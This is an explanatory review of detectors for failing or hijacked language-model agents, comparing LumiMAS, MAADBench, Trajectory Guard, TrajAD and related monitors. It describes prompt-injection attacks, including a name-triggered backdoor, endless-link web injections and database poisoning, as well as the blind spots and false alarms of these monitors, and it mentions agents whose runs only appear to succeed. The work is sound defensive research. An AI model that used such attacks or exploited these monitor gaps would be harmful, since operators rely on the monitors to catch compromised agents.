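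In the second failure, posterior collapse, the decoder does not use the latent variable, which is nearly the reverse of the first failure. Like the VRNN, a VRAE is vulnerable to this because its decoder has access to the earlier elements of the sequence. If those elements are enough to predict the next one, training may settle on an encoder that outputs the prior for every input, since this avoids the KL penalty.

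The reconstruction probability, the ELBO and the log-likelihood are then equal, and the VRAE has the same weaknesses as the DNA model. Methods that cluster latent vectors, such as those for the wind turbines and the patrolling robot, find no meaningful clusters. Likelihood regret is zero for every input, because changing the encoder does not affect the decoder's output.

Both failures would hide the agent stuck in a loop. In the two-event example, the best a collapsed decoder can do is give A a probability of 0.8 at every step, so the loop gets a misleading log-probability of −22.3. A decoder that makes full use of the latent variable may learn to reconstruct "only A" almost perfectly, which would bring the reconstruction log-probability close to zero and make the loop look even more normal.

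Collapse is easy to detect because the KL term stays near zero on all normal sequences. Engineers can make collapse less likely by giving the KL term a small weight early in training, or by hiding some of the previous elements from the decoder so that it has to use the latent variable. But as more information passes through the latent variable, the decoder can also reconstruct anomalies more easily.

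## Logs of multi-agent systems: LumiMAS and MAADBench

The looping agent in the two-event example looked normal because its score depended only on which events occurred. A detector that also measures how long each agent ran and how much text it produced should catch a loop easily. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles share a task.

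LumiMAS comes closest to applying the VRAE method to such agents. It trains LSTM autoencoders on benign runs only and flags runs with a high reconstruction error. The autoencoders are not variational, and both training and scoring use plain squared error. Evidence on agents is still limited in general. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists only nine studies that detect anomalies in agents' runs.

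### Three autoencoders

LumiMAS logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to the language model, every use of a tool, and any errors. Three detectors use these logs.

The **execution detector** receives a list of 35 numbers for each agent's turn, including the turn's duration, the number of tokens (word fragments) used, the number of failed tool calls, the length of the output and how often the agent repeated an action. An LSTM autoencoder compresses the whole sequence of lists into one code, then rebuilds the sequence from that code.

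The **text detector** processes the language model's outputs. A small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each output into an embedding of 384 numbers, and a second LSTM autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the sequence of embeddings. The embeddings should change noticeably if an agent drifts onto an unusual subject, but they may barely change if it makes a false statement worded much like a true one.

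The **combined detector** joins the codes from the other two and feeds them to a third autoencoder, made of linear layers and trained to rebuild the joined code. In the trip-planning application, it rebuilds 64 numbers from the execution detector and 32 from the text detector. It doesn't use the other detectors' reconstruction errors, which may be a weakness. Suppose a run takes ten times as long as usual, but the execution encoder, which wasn't trained on such runs, gives it an ordinary code. The execution detector then rebuilds a run of ordinary length and registers a large error. The combined detector receives only the ordinary code from the execution detector, so it can't detect the unusual length.

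### Applications and failures

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications with three or five agents each. The main results came from five applications built with the CrewAI framework. One plans trips, one writes Instagram posts about products, and one analyses home-inspection reports for estate agents. The other two answer questions and were designed only to provoke hallucinations (invented or unsupported answers) and biased answers. The remaining two applications, a story writer and a second version of the trip planner, were built with another framework, LangGraph. In the main experiments, all agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

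Hallucinations and biased answers arose without an attack, but the other failures came from attacks. Three of these were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker put malicious instructions or content into the user's request. One forced the model to answer in an invalid format, so the agent kept failing to process the answer and used up time and tokens. Another added false information. The third planted a backdoor, an instruction that takes effect only under a certain condition, such as the agent having a particular name. In the indirect prompt injection, instructions on a web page led the agent to follow one deceptive link after another. Finally, the researchers poisoned the database from which the estate agents' application retrieves information.

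The researchers recorded more than 2,000 benign runs of each application. The validation and test sets had 200 runs each, half of them with failures. The autoencoders never trained on a failure, but the researchers chose each alarm threshold to maximise the F1 score on the validation set, which requires labelled failures.

Using F1 instead of accuracy also makes it harder to see when a detector is no better than guessing. When half the runs are anomalous, a detector that flags every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. Its accuracy, the share of runs it classifies correctly, is only 0.5.

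### Results by type of failure

The table gives each detector's accuracy on the seven kinds of failure in the CrewAI applications. The detectors include LogBERT, the transformer that predicts hidden log events, and two LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether something is wrong. The averages in the last row weight each kind of failure equally.

| Failure | Execution | Text | Combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
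| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.574 | 0.686 |
| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.508 | 0.907 | 0.821 |
| Direct injection: false information | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.574 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Direct injection: invalid format | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.637 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| Direct injection: backdoor | 0.589 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.505 | 0.622 | 0.756 |
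| Indirect injection: endless links | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.547 | 0.526 |
| Poisoned database | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.738 |

Solomon and colleagues present the combined detector as their main result. It has an average F1 score of 0.754 and wrongly flags 26.7% of benign runs, so most of its alarms would be false if failures were rare.

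The combined detector does best on the endless links, with an F1 score of 0.941 and a false-positive rate of 6%. On the poisoned database, its accuracy of 0.477 is no better than guessing, and it flags 65% of the benign runs. A poisoned entry changes the content of an answer but not necessarily how long the agents take or which tools they use, so the execution features help little. The text detector does pick up a difference, but that signal is lost in the combined detector.

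One possible reason is that the combined detector has no bottleneck in this application. Its own code has 96 numbers, as many as its input, so it could copy that input. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the hallucination application the code is larger than the input, yet the combined detector has the highest accuracy in that row.

Bias is hard to detect for a different reason. The researchers suggest that it comes from the language model's training data, and that biased and unbiased runs therefore produce similar logs. If the failure is part of how the model usually behaves, a detector of unusual runs has few differences to detect.

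The text detector alone does better on average than the combined one. Its mean F1 score is 0.772 and its false-positive rate is 24.5%. Another variant, which feeds the execution features and embeddings into a single autoencoder, improves these to 0.796 and 23.3%. It also raises accuracy on the poisoned database to 0.719, but does worse than the combined detector on hallucinations and bias. Combining the two kinds of data can therefore help, but joining separately trained codes seems to be a poor way to do it.

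### Judges that take seconds

Unlike the autoencoders, the judges are prompted with a list of failure types to look for, receive each agent's input and output separately, and get no examples of how the application normally behaves. They can detect a stereotype in an answer even if such answers are common, which explains their lead on bias. But the GPT-4o judge flagged 87% of the benign runs of the Instagram application, possibly because its ordinary inputs and outputs resemble the listed failures.

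On average, the GPT-4o mini judge matches the combined detector's F1 score (0.755 against 0.754) but has a higher false-positive rate (36.2% against 26.7%). The larger GPT-4o does worse, with an F1 score of 0.712 and a false-positive rate of 40.3%. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. Solomon and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as an agent that could search the web before deciding, and its average F1 score was about the same as the plain GPT-4o judge's.

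The autoencoders have a clearer advantage in speed. The combined detector takes 0.057 seconds per decision on average, while the GPT-4o judge takes 8.4 seconds and its tokens cost money. LogBERT takes a few thousandths of a second, but its average F1 score is 0.668, almost exactly what flagging every run would achieve. The 0.057 seconds is the time the detector takes to process a log, and the test logs covered complete runs, so the experiments don't show how early in a run it could raise an alarm.

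LumiMAS can also pass flagged runs to a language model, which classifies the failure and can dismiss the alarm. In a separate set of results for the combined detector, this step lowered the average false-positive rate from 28% to 10%, but it also lowered recall from 76% to 68%. Processing took about ten seconds on average, which removed much of the speed advantage for flagged runs.

The methods rank differently on the two frameworks. On the LangGraph version of the trip planner, the judge's F1 score for the three direct injections was between 0.92 and 0.96, the text detector's was between 0.89 and 0.96, and the combined detector's was between 0.70 and 0.84. On the story writer, however, the combined detector reached 0.99 and the judge 0.89.

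### Counting steps as a competitor

LogBERT did well on the endless links even though it used only the types of logged events. An agent that keeps opening pages produces a long, repetitive log, so a simple limit on the number of steps might have caught most of these runs too. Solomon and colleagues did not test such a rule. This is an important omission because, on server metrics, an average of all the readings performed nearly as well as elaborate networks.

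Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, show that simple counts can work well. They summarised each run of two multi-agent applications, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, by 16 features such as the number of steps, tools and tokens. Support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around the normal runs without reconstructing them, classified 96% of the stock-market runs and 90% of the writing runs correctly. XGBoost, a supervised method based on decision trees, reached 98% and 95%.

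The labels made the task easier, though. The researchers counted a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, so the number of steps partly predicts the label. In the stock-market test, SVDD missed 16 of 438 anomalies. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without a loop or an error message, and XGBoost missed 13 of the same 16. Their low step counts made them resemble normal runs.

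Failures don't always make a run longer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that most failing customer-service agents gave up before the task was done. The number of steps still separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. Transcript length worked fairly well on airline tasks (0.740) but was slightly worse than guessing on retail tasks (0.456), where failing runs were a little shorter than successful ones. Any learned detector therefore needs to be compared with simple counts like these, but an operator could not rely on the same cut-off everywhere.

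### Retraining after a change

An autoencoder trained on one version of an application may flag the next version as anomalous. Solomon and colleagues made two separate changes to the CrewAI trip planner and tested the old detector without retraining it.

| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.250 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| Reworded description of one agent | 0.270 | 0.900 | 0.815 |
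| New tool for checking the weather | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.555 |

The rewording kept the meaning of the description, and the detector needed no retraining. Adding a weather-checking tool to the trip planner was a harmless improvement, but the detector then flagged nearly every run. It therefore caught every failure, but also raised false alarms on 89% of the benign runs. Two changes to one application are too few to support a general rule.

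Retraining the network takes less than five minutes on a GPU, or a little over an hour on a CPU. Collecting the new training data probably takes more work. An operator who follows the original procedure has to collect about 2,000 completed runs of the changed application, check that they are benign, and find new examples of failures for choosing the threshold. Solomon and colleagues did not test how many runs would be enough. Until the new detector is ready, the operator has to tolerate the old one's false alarms or switch it off, at a time when the change to the application makes new faults most likely.

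The researchers also trained separate detectors for agents that ran on another OpenAI model, o3-mini. The execution detector's accuracy on bias rose from 0.586 to 0.805, but the combined detector's accuracy on hallucinations fell from 0.765 to 0.605. They attribute the drop to o3-mini's shorter logs, which leave less text to analyse. Good results with one underlying model may therefore not carry over to another, even after retraining.

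The text can also change for reasons outside the agent. Naagarajan and Streif used the same embedding model as LumiMAS, but their score is the distance from the average successful run instead of a reconstruction error. When they replaced GPT-4o, which played the customer in their tests, with a freely available model, the AUROC of the text score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent was the same. A score based on the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes before each step, hardly changed (0.781 and 0.810). An operator needs access to the model's internals to use that score.

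### MAADBench: errors with known answers

LumiMAS's failures mostly come from deliberate attacks or applications designed to fail. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) instead collects mistakes that agents make while trying to do their job. It contains 5,200 traces from five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

The agents solve puzzles in a text-based escape room. In one room, a note contains two short Python programs and a hint about a thermometer. An observer agent must pick this note over a fake one whose code has a syntax error. A second agent works out what the programs return and uses the benchmark's rules to convert the result into a temperature change of 1,000,016 kelvin. The observer must then choose a thermometer that reads 88 °C over a fake one that reads −218 °C in a comfortable room. A third agent adds the change to the reading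 and should get 1,000,104 °C. Finally, the observer checks whether the puzzle is solved. In the hardest rooms, a planner must also choose the order of four puzzles, because solving one can lock the instruments needed for another.

A program generates the rooms along with their solutions, so it can label every step by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. The labelling needs no human annotators or LLM judges, so the researchers can produce new labelled traces whenever a new model appears. However, the tasks are artificial and all follow the same workflow.

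MAADBench labels a step an "anomaly" if it is wrong, whether or not it is unusual. In the subset used to compare detectors, 19.7% of the 17,180 steps are wrong. Over the full collection, GPT-4.1 calculated the final reading correctly only 41.5% of the time, so its wrong answers on this kind of step outnumber its correct ones. A detector that uses token counts, timings and embeddings may also barely distinguish a wrong number from the right one in an otherwise well-formed reply. The benchmark therefore tests whether detectors of unusual data can find errors, which is harder than finding runs with strange behavior.

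### How much the labels help

Ma and colleagues compared 25 detectors. Seven need no labels, including four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model used as LLM judges. Six train only on correct steps, as a VRAE would, so someone still has to establish which steps are correct. Eight use a small number of labelled errors, and four use a fully labelled training set.

The last column of the table gives the highest mean AUROC of any detector in the group, with the mean taken over seven kinds of step tested separately.

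| Training information | Detectors | Range of overall AUROC | Best overall | Best average within kinds of step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 7 | 0.378–0.596 | Gemma 4 judge | 0.64 |
| Correct steps only | 6 | 0.415–0.702 | DOMINANT | 0.61 |
| A few labelled errors | 8 | 0.516–0.803 | DeepSAD | 0.71 |
| Full labels | 4 | 0.796–0.878 | XGBoost | 0.78 |

Two of the 25 detectors reconstruct their input, and both train only on correct steps. One is a plain autoencoder that receives timings, token counts and an embedding of everything the agents have written so far. Its AUROC of 0.511 is not statistically distinguishable from that of random scores and is 0.37 below XGBoost's. The other, DOMINANT, represents the agents and their messages as a graph and reconstructs the connections and attached data. Its AUROC of 0.702 is the highest among detectors that don't use labelled errors,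 but 0.18 below XGBoost's. The paper doesn't describe either as variational or recurrent, so the results are only indirect evidence about a VRAE, which would process the steps in order.

DOMINANT's overall score also overstates how well it detects errors. Among steps of the same kind, its AUROC averages only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Its overall score probably comes from rating some kinds of step as more suspicious than others. In the evaluation data, 42.7% of the final calculations are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle is solved. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of step, a detector that gave every calculation the same high score and every check the same low score would have an AUROC of about 0.81, even though it couldn't tell wrong calculations from right ones.

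Supervised detectors benefit from the same effect. XGBoost's score falls from 0.878 overall to 0.78 within kinds of step, and its lead over the best unsupervised detector shrinks from 0.28 to 0.14. These averages are somewhat noisy because some kinds of step rarely fail. The plain autoencoder scores higher within kinds of step (0.59) than overall, but its signal is still weak.

The way Ma and colleagues split the data may also favour the supervised methods. They assigned individual steps to the training and test sets at random, so steps from the same trace can appear in both. Because an error often causes further errors later in the trace, a detector trained on one labelled error may recognise the text around the next. Testing on complete traces excluded from training would be closer to real use.

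Detection also depended on the model behind the agents, and was generally easiest on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and hardest on those from the GPT models. The AUROC of the largest Gemma judge, given a few examples in its prompt, differed by almost 0.38 between the easiest and hardest models. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied much less across models. One reason for the differences is that the models fail at different steps. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a valid next puzzle but picked the right clue only 46% of the time, while GPT-5.4 chose a valid puzzle 66% of the time and picked the right clue 98% of the time.

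An operator who switches models therefore changes both the normal traces and the typical errors. MAADBench's comparison doesn't measure the full effect of such a switch, because the training data included traces from all five models.

### Bad plans and silent anomalies

Errors in planning the order of the puzzles were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across all detectors. XGBoost reached 0.87, but the four Gemma judges without examples scored only 0.19 to 0.36 because they rated bad plans as more normal than good ones. A bad choice often looks harmless at first because it unlocks an instrument and locks nothing. The dead end appears only several moves later, so a judge that considers just the next move could easily prefer the bad choice.

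On average, the detectors flagged only 29% of the first errors in a chain of errors, 47% of those in the middle and 29% of the last ones. First errors were at most slightly harder to detect than the same kinds of error elsewhere. An operator would most like to catch the first error, since stopping the agents then could prevent the rest.

Ma and colleagues call an error **silent** if the agents still solve the puzzle in which it occurs, and **loud** if they fail. (Pathak and colleagues, like Naagarajan and Streif, instead call a failure "silent" if it produces no clear error signal.) Between 8% and 30% of the errors were silent, depending on the model. All errors in the final calculation are loud, because a wrong reading leaves the puzzle unsolved. Some silent errors are harmless. For example, an agent may skip a required conversion tool but convert the units correctly itself.

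Other errors do damage later. All the planning errors were silent by this definition, because the agents could solve the puzzle they had chosen even if that choice made the rest of the room unsolvable. A monitor that checks only whether each subtask succeeds would miss these errors.

Apart from formatting mistakes, which are easy to find, loud errors were often harder to detect than silent ones for detectors trained without labelled errors. A calculation that ruins the puzzle can still look like an ordinary calculation. Fully supervised detectors did better on loud errors, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.88. To train them, an operator needs many steps already marked as right or wrong. Escape rooms with known solutions provide these labels automatically, but most real tasks do not.

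## Plans of tool calls: the Trajectory Guard experiment

Another way to get labelled errors is to damage good traces. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, did this with agents' plans, the lists of steps an agent intends to take to complete a user's task. The detector trains only on good plans, and half of it is a recurrent autoencoder. Because a plan contains the intended steps but not the results that the tools return, the detector can raise an alarm before the agent acts, but it can't notice that a sensible step went wrong.

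### One network for the task, one for the plan

The same embedding model that LumiMAS uses turns the task description and each step of the plan into 384 numbers each. A small feed-forward network reduces the task's embedding to 128 numbers. A GRU processes the step embeddings in order, and its final state, also 128 numbers, is the plan's vector. A second GRU rebuilds the step embeddings from that vector. The two GRUs are laid out like a VRAE without the variational part.

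Training minimises a combined loss:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the step embeddings and their rebuilt versions. The contrastive loss pulls each task's vector towards the vector of its own plan and pushes it away from the plans of other tasks:

contrastive loss = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1)

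where d is the distance between two vectors. If a task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 1.1 from another, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the other plan is at least 1 further away than the right one. The other plans come from the same training batch of 16, so every task has 15 wrong plans to compare with and nobody needs to write any bad examples.

The paper doesn't specify how the two parts combine into one score for a new plan, though the weighted sum from training is the obvious guess. Advani chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a validation set of normal and anomalous plans, so this step depends on labelled anomalies.

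### Good plans and damaged copies

The plans came from two public collections. One, from the company Galileo, contains plain-English commands for fields such as banking and telecoms. The other, AgentAlign, contains structured tool calls, and Advani used only its harmless examples. Together they supplied 5,752 plans for training, 1,015 for validation and 1,000 normal plans for testing.

To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one, two or three bad steps into good plans. He asked for steps that fit the field and look plausible but are inconsistent with the rest of the sequence. One telecoms plan checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline number. GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download and a check for scheduled tower maintenance. Another plan has two steps, which look up new music releases and then a rock chart. GPT-5 inserted a command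 between them to close the music app and another at the end to open a podcast app. The test set has 836 damaged plans.

The table gives the results on the 1,836 normal and damaged test plans. The simple detectors in the last three rows received only the average of each plan's step embeddings.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
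| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| VAE | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | not reported |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | not reported |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | under 1 ms |

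Flagging every plan would give an F1 score of about 0.63 on this test, which is higher than the last two detectors scored. The VAE could partly distinguish damaged plans from normal ones. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 57% of the damaged plans and 8% of the normal ones, while Trajectory Guard flagged about 91% and 5%.

### Why averaging hides a bad step

Suppose that, along one dimension of the embedding, the averages of normal plans vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 1, and that a bad step lies 4 units from the other steps in its plan. The bad step moves the average by 0.8 in a plan of five steps, but by only 0.2 in a plan of 20. Both shifts are within the ordinary variation between tasks, so a VAE that receives only the average has little chance of detecting the bad step, however well it models normal averages.

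Averaging also discards the order of the steps. "Open the file, edit it, close it" and "close the file, edit it, open it" have the same average, so no detector that works on averages can tell them apart. A recurrent encoder receives each step separately and in order.

Order and detail should therefore make reconstruction work better, but the evidence that they do is weak. In an ablation study, which removes parts of a model to see what each contributes, the recurrent autoencoder alone reached an F1 score of 0.75, compared with the VAE's 0.69. These two figures come from different sets of plans and different embedding models. The ablation used the validation set, which has equal numbers of normal and damaged plans, so flagging every plan would already give 0.667. Advani also used the validation set to choose the threshold, which tends to inflate the score. So a difference of 0.06 doesn't show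 that adding recurrence to the VAE would have fixed it.

### A good plan for a different task

The other ablation results are easier to interpret, because all three versions faced the same validation plans.

| Training loss | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
| Matching plan to task only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Reconstruction alone cannot detect an ordinary plan that is wrong for the task, such as transferring a phone number when the user asked to dispute a charge. Suppose one training plan in 50 transfers a phone number. A model that is given only the plan assigns it a probability of 0.02, or a negative log-probability of 3.9, whatever the user wanted. If the model is also given the task of disputing a charge, the probability might be one in 100,000, which raises the negative log-probability to 11.5. An autoencoder that never receives the task cannot make this distinction,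 and neither could a perfect density model of plans.

As with the robot arm, what counts as normal depends on the situation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* also notes that some behaviour is anomalous only given the agent's task. A VRAE could take the task as an extra input to both encoder and decoder, much as the robot monitor RC-NF takes the robot's state, and then estimate how probable a plan is for that task. This requires enough examples of each kind of task, or a task embedding that lets the model generalise from similar tasks.

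However, the experiment supports this argument less directly than it seems to. GPT-5 had to insert steps that were inconsistent with the sequence, so each damaged copy still contains most of a correct plan for the right task, and none is a coherent plan for another task. Comparing the plan with the task helps to find the inserted steps, probably because they move the plan's vector away from the task, but the ablation doesn't measure how well this comparison catches a plan that is wrong as a whole.

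Before building the final model, Advani fine-tuned an embedding model to match tasks with plans, without any recurrent network. It also reached an F1 score of about 0.82, but training it on one format of plan could worsen its performance on the other.

### Longer plans, larger errors

Trajectory Guard's F1 score was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, where precision fell noticeably. Advani attributes the lower score to the fixed size of the plan's vector. A five-step plan has 1,920 embedding values and a 15-step plan has 5,760, but the encoder must compress either one to 128. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds long plans less accurately even when nothing is wrong with them, and more of them exceed the threshold.

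The true drop may be larger than the drop in these scores. GPT-5 only added steps, so the damaged copies tend to fall into the longer group. A higher share of anomalies raises precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector is no better.

Some of the apparent success at finding bad steps could also come from plan length alone, if reconstruction error rises with length and every damaged plan is longer than its original. In the two examples above, the plans grew from four steps to six and from two to four. Advani did not report how well a simple step count would detect damaged plans, or test plans in which GPT-5 replaced steps without adding any. The step count is probably the most useful missing control, given how well simple counts worked on other agent traces.

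There would be fewer false alarms if the threshold varied with the plan's length, as Park and colleagues' threshold varies with the stage of the feeding task. Advani instead suggests attention, which should help with long normal plans but would also make it easier for the decoder to copy a bad step. Even a plan of 15 steps is short for an agent. The largest agent workflow collected in *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had 121 recorded steps.

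### Failures from outside, without normal runs

Trajectory Guard was also tested on failures from two outside collections, which GPT-5 did not write for the experiment. It flagged 86% of the 3,802 anomalous traces from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. It also flagged 92% of the 184 failure logs from Who&When, which came from 127 multi-agent systems and in which annotators had marked the step responsible for the failure.

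Neither set, as Advani used it, includes normal traces, so no false-positive rate can be calculated for them. This matters because the traces come from different systems than the training plans and are partly written in different formats. An autoencoder trained on two kinds of plan might reconstruct any trace from an unfamiliar source badly, whether or not the run succeeded. Without successful runs from the same sources, we can't tell whether the detector detected the failures or just the change of source.

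### Faster than the judges, but which judges?

Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, which made it 17 times as fast as the fastest judge. It took 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which was still about 3.5 times as fast. Three of the four judges ran on their providers' servers, so their times include network delays.

Trajectory Guard isn't clearly more accurate than the LLM judges. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught more of the damaged plans (98% against 91%) with almost the same precision, without training on any of them. However, the judges were told to look for irrelevant, contradictory or out-of-order steps, which is quite close to what GPT-5 had been told to insert. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-mini all date from 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp is from September 2025. A current model would probably do better on anomalies this obvious, so the main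 reasons to use Trajectory Guard are time and cost.

Real failures can be much harder for a judge to detect. Naagarajan and Streif cite a later study by Advani of customer-service agents whose runs only appeared to succeed. No pairing of the five judges and five prompts tested reached an AUROC above 0.65. An agent that omits a required action still produces ordinary text and tool calls, with no out-of-place step for the judge to find. The omission would also be hard for an autoencoder to detect, since a shorter, normal-looking plan is if anything easier to reconstruct.

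### TrajAD: learning from labelled errors

The judges in these comparisons mostly work from a prompt, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one in *TrajAD*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to decide whether a complete trace is anomalous and identify the first wrong step. An agent could then go back to just before the error instead of starting again. The traces include the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results of those actions.

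Liu and colleagues created labelled errors for the training data with a more elaborate method than Advani's. They changed a step in a good trace and had a language model continue from there as if the error had happened. This produced 31,742 anomalous traces, paired with as many normal ones. About a third of the anomalous traces contain faulty reasoning or actions, a third contain loops and detours, and in the last third the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished. People who checked 500 of the traces agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

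The table compares TrajAD with the same model before fine-tuning. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the anomalous and normal classes. Flagging everything would therefore score only 0.33 here, and the figures aren't comparable with Trajectory Guard's. An error counts as located only if the model gives the right step number and a description that at least loosely matches the true one. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement after finding that models often guessed the number.

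| Model | Test | Macro-F1 | Errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | Familiar kinds of task | 0.704 | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | Familiar kinds of task | 0.818 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | Simulated physical tasks | 0.709 | 11.5% |
| TrajAD trained without physical tasks | Simulated physical tasks | 0.831 | 38.3% |
| TrajAD trained with physical tasks | Simulated physical tasks | 0.838 | 52.5% |

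The detector detected errors almost as well on a kind of task it had not trained on, but it was worse at identifying the step where they occurred. That is encouraging for an operator whose agents keep getting new tasks, but the result may partly reflect how the data was made. Everything after the altered step comes from a different language model from the one that wrote the original trace. The detector might partly learn to notice this change of model, which would occur at exactly the step it has to name.

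Liu and colleagues compared TrajAD only with small open models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and did not test any autoencoder. *OpenClawBench* (2026) includes a stronger competitor, a prompted GPT-5.4. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 9,809 labelled examples, beat it on traces from every agent model in the test. Some of that lead may come from learning what this benchmark counts as an anomaly, which a prompted judge has to infer from a short description. An operator gets the same benefit only by labelling traces according to their own standards.

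### No direct test of a VRAE on agents

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a VRAE, or of a per-step variational recurrent model such as the VRNN, on the traces of language-model agents. Trajectory Guard's own autoencoder is recurrent but not variational, as are the LSTM autoencoders of Solomon and colleagues. Trajectory Guard also tests a VAE as a baseline, but that model is not recurrent. Even on the feeding robot, where a variational recurrent model beat a recurrent autoencoder, the benefit of the variational part was uncertain.

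Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor of this kind but don't test it. At every step, a model with latent variables predicts what the AI system will do next, and the score is the negative log-probability of what the system then does. One latent variable follows the current interaction, while three slower ones represent lasting problems with the system's data, hardware or model. They list the VRNN among several networks that could be used for this.

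The paper illustrates the idea with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer, but the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The score is −log 0.04 = 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5. All these numbers are assumed for illustration. If the 4% were accurate, the monitor would also flag 4% of the answers to such questions during normal operation. The paper proves bounds on false alarms and detection delay, but the bounds require conditions, such as Gaussian dynamics, that nobody has checked on a real agent.

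Tests of other detectors give some idea of what a VRAE would face. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with others, including a graph autoencoder of the same broad type as DOMINANT. Trained only on normal runs, it caught 86.9% of 808 anomalous runs and flagged 2.1% of the normal ones. They removed the text and corrected for the size of each graph, so length can't explain the result. But the normal and anomalous runs came from different collections, which may differ in many ways besides the failures. On MAADBench, where correct and incorrect steps came from the same agents, DOMINANT did much worse.

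*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) offers better evidence that memory is useful. Its monitor is an echo-state network, a recurrent network with fixed random internal weights and a trained output layer. It learned from healthy runs and scored each step as it happened, whereas Trajectory Guard waits for a complete plan. The monitor caught 71% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It outscored a detector without memory by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and by 0.40 when at least nine did.

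When the same monitor was moved to a new deployment without adjustment, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy runs from that deployment raised its AUROC to 0.885. The study also included a check with no learned model. This check uses the tool results to recompute any total the agent reports, and confirms that the agent made every required call. In a direct comparison, recomputing the totals alone caught 60% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs.

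## Hijacked agents: rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

When researchers moved the echo-state monitor to a new deployment, its AUROC fell almost to chance level. Few of the other agent experiments tested a monitor this way. Two studies from 2026 examine detectors of hijacked agents (agents that have begun to follow an attacker's instructions) under less favourable conditions than usual. They vary the tasks, tools and data, and one also calculates what happens when attacks are rare. Their main detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks and don't reconstruct their input, so the results are only indirect evidence about a VRAE's scores. However, the arithmetic of rare attacks applies to every detector, as do many of the flaws in the data.

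### Tool names and text

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, asked which parts of an agent's log reveal an attack. The study's sessions came mainly from RAS-Eval, the security benchmark that Advani also used. They cover 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, file management and databases. Of the 4,402 sessions, 605 are benign and 3,797 contain an attack. In about four-fifths of the attacks, the attacker altered both the arguments a tool received and the response it returned. In the rest, the attacker altered only one of the two.

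Zavrak described each tool call with two sets of features, metadata and content. The metadata are the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. The content features are embeddings of the arguments and the response, produced by the same small model that LumiMAS uses. A neural network then classified the whole session. The table shows its AUROC with each set of features, both on tasks absent from training and with sessions split randomly between training and test sets.

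| Features | New tasks | Random split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

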